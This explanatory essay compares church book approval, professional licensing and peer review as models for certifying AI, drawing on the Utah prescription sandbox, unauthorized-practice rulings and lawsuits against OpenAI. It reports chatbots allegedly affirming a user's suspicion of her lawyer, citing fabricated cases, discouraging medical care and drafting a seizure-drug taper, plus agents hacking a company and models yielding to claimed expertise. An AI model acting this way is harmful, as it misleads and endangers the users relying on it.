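# Certifying who may speak with authority: imprimaturs, professional licences and editorial review applied to AI

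## How churches, professions and journals certify speech, and how AI answers differ

Certifying speech means telling the public that someone competent has checked the speaker or the text. The Catholic Church approves certain books before publication, American states license doctors and lawyers, and scholarly journals ask experts to read manuscripts before accepting them. AI systems now answer many of the questions that people used to take to a doctor, a lawyer, a priest or a library, and regulators have started to try the older procedures on them.

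In Utah, a patient who has nearly run out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, can ask a chatbot to renew the prescription. Doctronic, a health technology company, launched the chatbot in January 2026. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the patient first confirms their identity on a website. The chatbot then asks about their prescriptions and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Harder requests go to a doctor on Doctronic's telehealth service.

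State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, so Utah allowed Doctronic's chatbot to renew prescriptions through a "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials waive laws for a company with a promising product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets the chatbot renew, for 30, 60 or 90 days, a drug that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and in the first phase a licensed practitioner authorises every request. In July the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. By October three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, had pilots in the state, as Bruce reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

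If a doctor had renewed the lisinopril instead, the doctor's licence would have guaranteed certain qualifications. *About Physician Licensure*, a guide from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), lists the requirements: graduation from medical school, postgraduate training, a pass in a national examination, and adherence to recognised standards of conduct. The patient could also have complained to a state board. But a licence certifies a person, so it would not have guaranteed that the renewal was a good idea, or that the doctor had taken the patient's blood pressure that day. It covers thousands of later decisions that nobody will check, on the theory that someone with this training, and this much to lose, will mostly decide well.

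The chatbot's permission rests on other grounds, and people in the field disagree about whether they are enough. A critic pointed out in Drug Topics (2026) that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who asks for more lisinopril, but Doctronic's system cannot. Whether the system should have to see the patient's existing medical record was still under discussion in May, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that Utah had ended up "giving something that is not human a medical license". He does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

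### Three institutions

The Catholic system of book approval goes back to the first decades of printing. In 1515 the Fifth Lateran Council, a general council of the Church, ordered church officials to censor books before printing. In the council's decree *On printing books*, Pope Leo X wrote of wanting to bring back "to the path of truth those going astray". The decree objected to books that, in the translation at History of Information, "promote errors in faith as well as in daily life". Rome later added a standing office, the Congregation of the Index. According to the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *To Promote and Safeguard the Faith* (2015), Pius V began the office in 1571 and Gregory XIII formally established it in 1573 to examine suspect books, correct some and list the forbidden ones.

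Today's rules are much narrower. They took their present form in a decree of the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith (1975), and the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* of 1983 repeats most of them nearly word for word. Bibles, prayer books, catechisms and religion textbooks need approval, which the Church only recommends for other books on theology or morals. A censor who finds no conflict with doctrine gives a *nihil obstat* ("nothing stands in the way"), and the bishop may then grant the *imprimatur* ("let it be printed"). The stated purpose is to prevent harm to the faith or morals of Catholics, so the censor considers only doctrine, and an approved catechism can still contain historical errors.

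The early American states let medical societies control entry to the profession, but nearly all of them later abandoned medical licensing. Illinois repealed its penalties for unlicensed practice in 1826, and Louisiana, the last state in the wave, followed in 1852. Licensing boards returned in earnest from the 1870s, and by 1910 nearly every state had one with its own examination. Lawyers' licences took their modern form in the same period. According to *The History of the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2012), legislators were worried about unqualified practitioners, who often had degrees from schools that were little more than diploma mills. By 1883 the Illinois board had named 24 schools whose graduates could not get a licence.

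Medical licensing laws were only partly meant to protect the public. Sandvick (2014), in *Licensing American Physicians*, found that mainstream doctors first promoted the laws to marginalise their homeopathic and "eclectic" competitors, and only later worked with the educated members of those schools to get the laws passed. Designers of an AI certification scheme should expect similar motives, since established professions and established AI companies both stand to gain from strict requirements.

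Editorial review is the newest of the three in its present form. Refereeing began in learned societies that wanted to protect their reputations, but journals generally adopted it, and people began calling it "peer review", only in the 1960s and 1970s. It now aims to keep unsound research from being published under a journal's name, since other researchers and the public will rely on it. Critics, many of them in biomedicine, point to the errors and frauds it has missed.

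### Three mechanisms

Churches, professions and journals share three tools. Credentialing means approving a speaker, after examination or training, to speak or act in a field. Pre-clearance means checking a text, or the source of many texts, before it reaches the public. Revocation means withdrawing permission given to a speaker or a text.

A certifier also has to decide what happens to people who go without approval. A licence is legal permission to do work that is an offence without it. Certification is a public statement that a person, text or system met a standard, and work without it may still be lawful. American medicine uses both. FSMB's *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* explains that state boards issue one undifferentiated licence for the practice of medicine, and that a doctor does not need specialty certification to obtain it. A licensed doctor without a cardiology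 certificate therefore breaks no licensing law by treating hearts. A voluntary certificate for chatbots would help patients who look for it, but it would not keep uncertified chatbots off the market.

| | Credentialing | Pre-clearance | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic book approval | Some. Teachers of theology make a profession of faith when they take up a post; members of religious orders need a superior's permission to publish on religion | Main tool. Required for Bibles, catechisms, prayer books and religion textbooks | Some. Bishops may condemn a published work |
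| Medical and legal licensing | Main tool. Degree, examination and, for doctors, supervised training | Almost none. Nobody reads a doctor's advice before the patient hears it | Strong. Boards and courts can suspend or remove a licence |
| Editorial review | Little. An author needs no licence to submit | Main tool. Editors and referees read the manuscript | Some. Journals retract papers |

The proportions depend on the kind of speech. A doctor gives advice privately, many times a day, to people who need it immediately, so a board could not review it all beforehand. Books and articles are fewer and remain in use for longer, so a censor or referee has time to read them first. AI answers are as numerous and private as a doctor's advice, but a single source produces a very large number of them, and a certifier could examine that source before release, much as a censor examines a book. The definition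 of pre-clearance above therefore includes the source of many texts.

### How an AI answer comes about

A model version is one fixed set of trained parameters, often many billions of numbers, that a company sets by training the model on a great deal of text and then freezes. The company running the service adds operator instructions, which the user normally never sees. These might restrict the chatbot to prescription renewals or tell it to refer patients with chest pain to a doctor. The user's prompt, in this case the patient's own words, comes next. A system like Doctronic's also has tools and data, such as the pharmacy database. The model version together with its instructions, tools, data and setting of use makes up a deployment, and the same version can be deployed carefully or recklessly.

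The model then writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because of this random sampling, the same question can get different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a 70% chance of beginning its answer "Yes, renew it", a 20% chance of beginning by asking for a recent blood-pressure reading, and a 10% chance of beginning "No". If ten patients send exactly the same question, the chance that all ten are told "yes" is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. Operators can reduce the randomness, and the same input will then mostly give the same output.

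But patients word their questions differently, and wording can change an AI's answer even when it shouldn't. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) gave language models questions along with an answer endorsed by a person in the prompt, and varied that person's claimed expertise. The higher the claimed expertise, the more the models' accuracy rose when the endorsed answer was right and fell when it was wrong. Models misled by a supposed expert also became more confident in the error. Models that reason at length before answering were about as susceptible as the rest. A patient who adds "my cardiologist says it's fine to stay on this" may therefore get a different answer, even if no cardiologist said so.

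A certifier who asks a chatbot a question once sees one of the answers it might give to that wording in that deployment. To learn more, the certifier has to repeat the question, vary it, and record the exact version and instructions used.

### Five differences

An AI system differs from a doctor, an author or a scholar in five ways that matter to a certifier: it answers questions on every subject, runs in millions of copies, changes with each version, can imitate any credential, and cannot itself be punished.

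An examination usually covers one field, but a general chatbot answers questions in many. The American approval process for medical AI suits a tool from one manufacturer with one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions, according to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. A general chatbot will discuss the lesion, the insurance claim and the funeral rite in one conversation, and one company may have built the model, a second adjusted it and a third supplied an add-on. Some critics think the breadth is itself a weakness. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that expertise depends on knowing which colleagues to trust, that people learn this mostly face to face, and that a model trained on fringe science along with the rest lacks this knowledge. A model that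 reliably sorted sound work from unsound would count against this theory. The paper's demonstration that someone can readily adjust a model to give misleading answers is harder to dismiss. It covers two areas of physics, the fine-structure constant and the detection of gravitational waves.

The same error rate does more harm at a larger scale. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day and makes a serious mistake with one in a thousand will harm somebody about every fifty working days. A chatbot with that error rate and a million consultations a day makes a thousand such mistakes daily. The chatbot is also likely to repeat the same few mistakes, because every copy has the same parameters, whereas a thousand doctors tend to make different ones. But this uniformity also helps the certifier, who can learn about every copy of a version by examining one, provided the rest of the deployment is the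 same.

A company can replace an AI model overnight and keep the product's name, so the model in use may not be the one a certifier examined. Doctors change too, but gradually, and they are recognisably the same people ten years after passing their examinations. Under canon 829 of the Catholic Church's Code of Canon Law, approval of a publication covers the original text but not new editions or translations. Applied strictly to AI, that rule would require a new approval for every update, including those that repair a fault.

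A model trained on the writing of doctors, lawyers and theologians can reproduce the vocabulary, caution and manner of each, and can call itself a physician if an instruction or a user leads it to. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI outputs can be indistinguishable from human judgement although the process behind them is not a form of judgement. Philosophers dispute the claim about the process, but the similarity of the outputs is enough to cause problems for certifiers, because laypeople who used to get some information from the way a professional talked now get much less.

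Finally, it is not obvious whom to punish when an AI system gives a bad answer. When a medical board suspends a doctor, it protects the next patient and gives every other doctor a reason to be careful. Withdrawing a chatbot also protects the next user, but it can deter carelessness only through the people and companies around the chatbot. A licensing proposal by Bressman and three co-authors, summarised by Penn LDI, would let a board put an AI system on probation, require repairs or revoke its licence. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable where the licence is restricted or the task risky, and the developer would be liable where the system works with more autonomy. Somebody has to be liable if, in the words of *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, "reasons can be demanded, errors can be owned".

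### The novice and the experts

Certification serves people who cannot judge the speech themselves. A cardiologist can tell whether a colleague's advice about lisinopril is sound without looking up the colleague's licence, but a patient can't. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this problem its best-known modern statement in *Experts* (2001), which asks how a layperson can be justified in trusting one supposed expert over another. *Experts* traces the question to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

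Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs in a field, more than the vast majority of people, and the skill to answer new questions in it. A novice has no opinions in the field, or none worth relying on, and so cannot check an expert's claims against their own knowledge, as scientists do with one another. Much of what an expert says is "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot find out whether it is true. Later work on AI adds that authority is relative to the listener. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Jäger's definition of an authority for a person as someone that person correctly believes to be able and prepared to help, thanks to a substantially better position in the subject. The same chatbot could then be an authority for a patient but not for a cardiologist.

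Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (which include degrees and licences), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Arguments help a little, because a novice can notice that one side answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman is wary of relying on how quick and smooth a reply is, since good debaters and well-coached witnesses can reply this way without knowing more. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly about everything, so these qualities are almost no evidence that an AI answer is reliable.

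Agreement is where the mathematics comes in. Let H be the claim that renewal is safe, and X and Y two advisers who both endorse it. A novice who reasons by Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of H by a likelihood ratio, the probability of hearing these endorsements if H is true divided by the probability of hearing them if H is false. For both advisers together the ratio is

[P(X endorses | H) × P(Y endorses | X endorses, H)] ÷ [P(X endorses | not-H) × P(Y endorses | X endorses, not-H)]

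Suppose X endorses safe renewals 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30% of the time. X's endorsement alone gives a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves a novice from even odds to 75% confidence that a renewal is safe. If Y is equally good, judges independently and also endorses it, the ratio becomes 9 and the novice reaches 90%. But if Y always repeats X, Y's agreement has probability 1 whether the renewal is safe or not, so the novice stays at 75%. Goldman's point also covers partial copying. Even if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, Y's agreement adds nothing if that rate is the same for safe and unsafe renewals. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, but accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea.

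Second opinions are a less reliable check when they come from chatbots. Asking the same model twice shows a patient how consistent its answers are, but doesn't reveal an error it makes every time. Two apps with different names may run on the same model, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Patients usually can't find out which model an app uses, but a certifier could require companies to disclose it.

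Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who grant them are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they themselves consider basic. The value of a credential therefore depends on the certifiers, and a whole field can share a bias or money can influence its conclusions. Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored research reports on cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI company that tests its own product has the same conflict of interest as the drug companies.

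This leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can't yet check a prediction that a solar eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something. Novices can verify a few experts this way and then reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts train and vouch for, as licensing requires.

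Both halves need rework for AI. The inference from teacher to pupil is weak when the pupil learned from a vast amount of text and no proven practitioner watched it learn, which is one reason Bressman's group wants a supervised "residency" for AI systems. Track records are easier to gather for a chatbot than for a doctor, since a tester can run a single version through thousands of past cases with known outcomes in an afternoon. The patient with the lisinopril can't do this, and because high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, a bad renewal feels the same as a good one for months, so somebody else has to track the results.

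## Deciding which speech needs permission

Someone has to check AI answers on the public's behalf but can't check them all. Most speech about health, law and religion has never needed permission, so a certifier must first decide which speech does. Churches and legislatures have decided this by the type of text, the act the speaker performs, or the status the speaker claims.

### Types of text

The Vatican's Code of Canon Law sets different requirements for different religious books. Under canon 825, nobody may publish an edition of the Bible unless the Holy See or the country's conference of bishops has approved it. A catechism, which summarises Church teaching for instruction, needs only the local bishop's approval under canon 827. A schoolbook on theology, church history or morals may be published without approval, but schools may not teach from it until church authorities approve it. For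 other books on these subjects, the canon recommends that authors consult the bishop. Canon 823 gives this recommendation some force by letting bishops demand to see any Catholic's writing on faith or morals.

The Code gives no reason for these grades, but they match fairly closely how much readers are likely to rely on each kind of text. Catholics read the Bible as God's word and a catechism as the Church's own account of what it teaches. Pupils don't choose their textbooks and usually can't judge them. An adult who buys a theologian's book knows it is one person's view and can compare it with others. Canon 827 also forbids churches to display, sell or give away books on religion or morals that lack approval, although ordinary shops may sell them. Someone who picks up the same book in a church will reasonably assume that the Church vouches for it.

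Sorting by type of text doesn't help much with a general chatbot, which can write every type. Canon 824 applies the rules to writings meant for public distribution, which doesn't obviously include a reply that one person reads at home. The rules about schools and churches carry over better because they depend on where people use the text. A diocese can't approve everything a general model might write about the Trinity, but it can decide which chatbot to put on a parish website or use in a religion class. Some courts already make this kind of choice. Pierga (2026) reports in *GPT, Esquire* that the federal court for northern New York has a "virtual assistant" for people without lawyers, and that Alaska's courts developed a chatbot with LawDroid. People will probably trust a chatbot more on a court's own website, so the court has more reason to test it.

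### Acts

Legislators regulate medicine and law mainly by reserving certain acts for licence holders. California makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for an ailment without a licence, and every American jurisdiction reserves the practice of law for licensed lawyers. The legal monopoly was once much looser. Kalish (2026) recounts in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its supreme court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, because the licensing law protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In 1917, when companies had begun to compete with lawyers for office work, Illinois also banned corporations from providing legal services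 to customers.

Read literally, a ban on unlicensed diagnosis would cover a mother who tells her son he has a cold. Judges and regulators limit such laws partly by distinguishing general information from advice on one person's case. Judge Lewis Kaplan, of the federal court in Manhattan, relied on this distinction in March 2026 when he upheld New York's rules against unlicensed legal advice. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers to help people answer debt-collection lawsuits. Kaplan wrote that Upsolve could post its training guide online, including its advice on when to raise each defence, but that its volunteers could not tell a specific person what to do in their case. In his view, people are most likely to rely on bad advice, and to be harmed by it, when it is about their own case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026)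 reprints much of the ruling.

The patient with the lisinopril can cross this line in a few messages. "What does this drug do?" and "Can it cause a cough?" have the same answers for everyone. The drug relaxes the blood vessels, which lowers blood pressure, and it can cause a cough. If the patient then writes, "I've had a dry cough since March. Could it be the pills?", the answer depends on one person's history, but a careful reply can stay general by explaining that the cough is a known side effect and that a doctor can prescribe something else. "My blood pressure has been normal for a month. Should I stop taking it?" calls for a decision about treatment. Anyone who answers "yes" has judged that this patient no longer needs the drug, and may be badly wrong, since normal readings may only show that the drug is working. If the patient asks for a schedule for coming off it, the reply is a treatment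 plan.

The same words can be information or advice, depending on the context. "People who get a cough on lisinopril can usually switch to another type of drug" is information in a leaflet, but it comes close to advice when it answers a patient who has just described a cough. Unlike a leaflet's text, a chatbot's answer depends on the whole conversation so far. Once the patient has mentioned a cough and a month of normal readings, even a general-sounding answer is partly about that patient.

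Software raised this problem before chatbots did. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms from a user's answers, was practising law without a licence. The Texas legislature quickly exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then vacated the judgment. Eran Kahana, a lawyer who has written about the issue since 2011, argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) that a system crosses the line into practising law when its makers let it go beyond comparative information and draw a legal conclusion about one user's situation. His early example was a car buyer who asks Siri whether a warranty is reasonable and hears that it matches those of thirteen other dealers nearby. Kahana thought this came close to the line, but that the buyer gained a lot and no lawyer would have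 done the work anyway.

Reliance matters here as it does in canon law. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a person becomes a lawyer's client by seeking and receiving legal advice in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. Pierga thinks a human who gave some of ChatGPT's legal answers would probably be practising law under that test. But the court devised the test to decide when lawyers owe duties to the people they advise, so it applies to an unlicensed adviser only by analogy.

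### Claimed status

A state can also leave an activity unrestricted and forbid only the unlicensed use of a professional title. Posing as a doctor, known as holding out, is usually an offence even if the advice is good. Such a rule is fairly easy to enforce because an inspector can check a sign or an advertisement without judging the medical advice. It also protects the credentials that novices rely on as evidence of expertise. In March 2026 New York legislators were advancing a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

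But a title rule lets through anyone who gives advice without claiming a title. Upsolve's volunteers planned to call themselves "Justice Advocates", and a rule against posing as a lawyer would not have stopped them. Such a rule would also miss some marketing. Kahana points out that OpenAI told users that ChatGPT could pass the bar exam. Someone with a legal problem could easily treat that as a reason to rely on ChatGPT's advice, even though the statement isn't a claim to hold a licence.

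### Free speech

The First Amendment also constrains American states, because advice is speech. Courts apply one of three tests to laws that may restrict speech. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that single out speech by its content, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it seldom succeeds. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Rational-basis review requires only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim.

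In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), California defended a law that made crisis pregnancy clinics give their clients certain statements, arguing that "professional speech" deserves less protection than other speech. The Supreme Court refused to recognise such a category, a decision Justice Neil Gorsuch summarised in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Courts still apply a less strict test when a law requires businesses to disclose plain facts, or when it regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, as with a doctor's duty to explain the risks of an operation.

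Upsolve's case directly tested a licensing requirement. New York gives people sued over debts a one-page answer form with checkboxes, and Upsolve wanted its volunteers to give free advice on which boxes to tick. One district judge blocked the state from enforcing its rules against them because the rules probably could not survive strict scrutiny. In September 2025 the federal appeals court vacated that order (Second Circuit, 2025). It agreed that the rules regulate speech, but held that they need to pass only intermediate scrutiny because they depend on the "purpose, focus, and circumstance" of the advice, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026) reports. Kaplan then applied that test and ruled for the state.

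Upsolve said its volunteers' advice would be reliable and truthful. Kaplan called that beside the point, because a court has to consider everyone who might give such advice without a licence, not just one applicant's promises. He accepted that New York could have asked for shorter, targeted training, but he left that choice to the legislature. By this reasoning, even if a legal chatbot were accurate and scored well on tests, its makers would need a new law, or an exemption like the one New York already gives to people with two semesters of law school who work under lawyers in an approved programme. Upsolve has appealed again. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, the main question is whether the state must produce evidence that the advice harms anyone.

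On 30 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's decision on Upsolve, and the next day it decided *Chiles*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking, challenged a state law that bars licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts had called this a regulation of treatment and applied rational-basis review. By eight votes to one, the Supreme Court held that they should have applied a much more demanding test. The law discriminated by viewpoint because it allowed Chiles to support a client's gender transition but not to help a client who wanted to reverse one. Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, and that an interest in qualifications does not let a state dictate a professional's opinions. He argued that, on Colorado's theory,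 a state could have banned counsellors from affirming gay clients when psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder.

Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority but wrote separately that a rule limiting health-care speech without favouring one viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that Colorado was regulating a medical treatment, as states have long done, and that the speech was incidental to it. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* predicts a spate of challenges to limits on what professionals may tell their clients.

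No court appears to have applied these decisions to the output of an AI system, but advocates have started to. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, reads *Chiles* as defeating the argument that a law barring AI systems from making certain recommendations merely regulates business conduct. That reading goes further than the holding, which concerned a human speaker and a law that favoured one side of a debate. A court would also have to decide whose speech an AI answer is. A company can argue that it speaks through the system it built, and users have their own interest in receiving information. The company's argument will be less convincing if it tells another court that its system only predicts words.

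Still, the decisions offer designers some guidance. A requirement that a system pass a general test before it advises individual patients looks like a qualification. A ban on recommending a particular contested treatment looks more like the law in *Chiles*. This distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because examiners can judge an AI system only by its output and must decide which answers to mark wrong. Their test should be easier to defend if it penalises factual errors and missed warnings and leaves out questions on which competent doctors disagree.

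### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The best-known test of these boundaries began with a disability claim. According to the insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, Graciela Dela Torre settled the claim in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he said the release prevented it. She uploaded his correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and tried to reopen the case herself, using ChatGPT to draft her filings. Kalish counts two lawsuits and more than 60 filings, which included a fabricated citation.

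Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, seeking $10.3 million. It alleges that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, aided an abuse of the court's process and practised law without a licence. The *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) claims that ChatGPT "engages in the practice of law" by providing users with legal analysis, advice, research and drafts. Nippon brought the licensing claim under Illinois's older statute, which legislators wrote for unlicensed individuals, rather than the 1917 ban on corporations practising law, which Kalish considers the obvious fit.

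OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It calls ChatGPT a tool and research aid that widens access to justice, and says that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* quotes passages in which OpenAI argues that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and to use a tool in doing so. OpenAI says any bad arguments she made were her responsibility and a matter for the judge in her own cases. It also argues that ChatGPT, which generates text by predicting words, cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's first two claims require.

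Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the product and is responsible for it. It also cited OpenAI's report on an incident in which a swarm of AI agents hacked into another company. In it, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon says contradicts the picture of a mere word predictor. The motion to dismiss was still pending in October 2026.

The argument about intent may well decide the first two claims, but it has little bearing on the licensing claim, which depends more on whether ChatGPT is like a book or a friend. People who represent themselves may use any book of legal forms. An unlicensed friend who told Dela Torre that her lawyer was wrong and then wrote her motions would be breaking the law, and Kalish thinks the case would be clear-cut. Like the friend, ChatGPT assessed her situation and drafted documents for it. But as with a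 book, she alone decided what to file, and nobody at OpenAI had to know that she existed. Nippon alleges that OpenAI did know of her chats from monitoring conversations, which could matter a good deal if the court accepts it.

Nippon is also an unusual plaintiff for a licensing claim, because the Illinois court of 1841 wanted to protect the person who received the bad help, and Nippon was the opponent of the woman ChatGPT had helped. Kahana expects the licensing claim to be the weaker part of the case because the statutes were meant for humans who hold themselves out as lawyers. He would instead treat ChatGPT as a defective product. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and he argues that OpenAI could have built the system to refuse tailored legal conclusions. When he wrote in March 2026, no court had applied product liability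 law to a generative AI system in this setting.

### Medical advice and therapy

Patients and their families have made similar claims in California. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, saying that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a near-fatal pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. He argues that ChatGPT had moved from giving information to practising medicine, while OpenAI says that the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he also alleges the advice was often presented as spiritual guidance. A bishop's censor would have examined the spiritual guidance and a medical board the medical advice,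 but neither would have had a reason to examine the two together.

Another suit alleges a more extreme case than the questions about lisinopril. The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If they are right, ChatGPT wrote a treatment plan for one person, and a human who did that without a licence would have little defence. A third suit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. In both suits, proving that the advice caused the harm may be as hard as proving that it was medical practice.

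Some legislatures have acted without waiting for the courts. By November 2026 seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Illinois still lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork, but not to conduct therapy. Utah, by contrast, has allowed chatbots to renew prescriptions under state supervision.

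The bans forbid a kind of act, and therapy is especially hard to define because it consists mostly of conversation. A product sold as a therapist is easy to identify, but a general chatbot that someone talks to every night about a divorce may do much the same thing without being called a therapist. The bans may also face a First Amendment challenge. They seem more likely to survive one than the law in *Chiles*, because a state that forbids all AI therapy isn't favouring one view of what therapists should say. That would make the bans viewpoint-neutral, and Kagan left open how courts should treat such rules.

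### A system that answers everything

Requiring permission for particular acts, such as giving personal advice, works tolerably for people because most of them rarely do those things without a licence. Prosecutors ignore the mother and the neighbour, and the few amateurs who set up in business are easy to find. This discretion breaks down with a general-purpose chatbot, which may receive thousands of personal questions about drugs and lawsuits in an hour. Answering each one could be an offence under the law of a different state. The chatbot's operator could comply by refusing every question that mentions the user's own circumstances. But its filter could not reliably tell personal questions from general ones, so a cautious company would probably refuse many general questions too. Users would then lose information that Kaplan's ruling leaves anyone free to publish.

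Exempting chatbots from licensing also harms the people licences were meant to protect. No medical board can discipline ChatGPT, and people who consult it instead of a lawyer may give up confidentiality without realising it. Kahana describes two rulings from the same day in February 2026. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the rule protecting lawyers' working papers covered documents that a criminal defendant had made with the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Privilege requires a relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties and faces discipline, and the defendant had not used Claude at a lawyer's direction. In Michigan, a magistrate judge protected material that a woman had prepared with ChatGPT, because she was acting as her own counsel.

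AI-written court filings also create work for opponents and courts, who have to read and answer them. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Detection software makes mistakes, so the figure is uncertain, but Kalish reports that the share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Not all of these filings are frivolous, and many may be better than what the same people would have written without AI.

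The usual reply is that a licence protects nobody who can't afford a lawyer. People without lawyers brought half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025, according to Pierga. For someone who would otherwise ignore a debt-collection suit and lose by default, the alternative to a chatbot is no help. Berry and Greenberg (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Upsolve v. James*, argue that established lawyers pushed for the restrictions to limit competition, much as Sandvick found with mainstream doctors. Jonah Perlin, a Georgetown law professor whom Pierga interviewed, thinks that AI on balance gives access to people who would not otherwise have it, but he worries that it can look convincing while being factually wrong.

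This reply is strong for Upsolve's clients, whose problem fits on a one-page form. It is weaker for Dela Torre, who had a lawyer and rejected his advice, apparently because ChatGPT's answers matched what she already suspected. Organisations that work for poor litigants are also divided. In the Second Circuit, the NAACP and the National Center for Access to Justice supported Upsolve, while a coalition of civil legal services groups, civil rights organisations and consumer-law experts supported the state, according to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*. The main question is how often the unlicensed help is wrong and how much damage its errors do, compared with having no help. Kaplan decided the case without evidence on this. Lawyers could gather such evidence for a chatbot by marking its answers to a set of debt cases.

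Kahana proposes a safe harbour for legal AI as a compromise. A third party would vet a system before release, roughly as Apple reviews apps, and certification would reduce the developer's liability. The system would have to refuse to give tailored legal conclusions whatever the user typed, keep records of how it reached any legal answer, and tell users what information it lacks about their court and jurisdiction. The records and warnings seem practical. The refusals are more doubtful, because a language model has no fixed list of forbidden outputs. Developers would need a second program to judge whether each answer is tailored, and that program would have to draw a line that judges find hard to draw. A system that refused reliably would also be of little use to Upsolve's clients, who need to know which boxes to tick.

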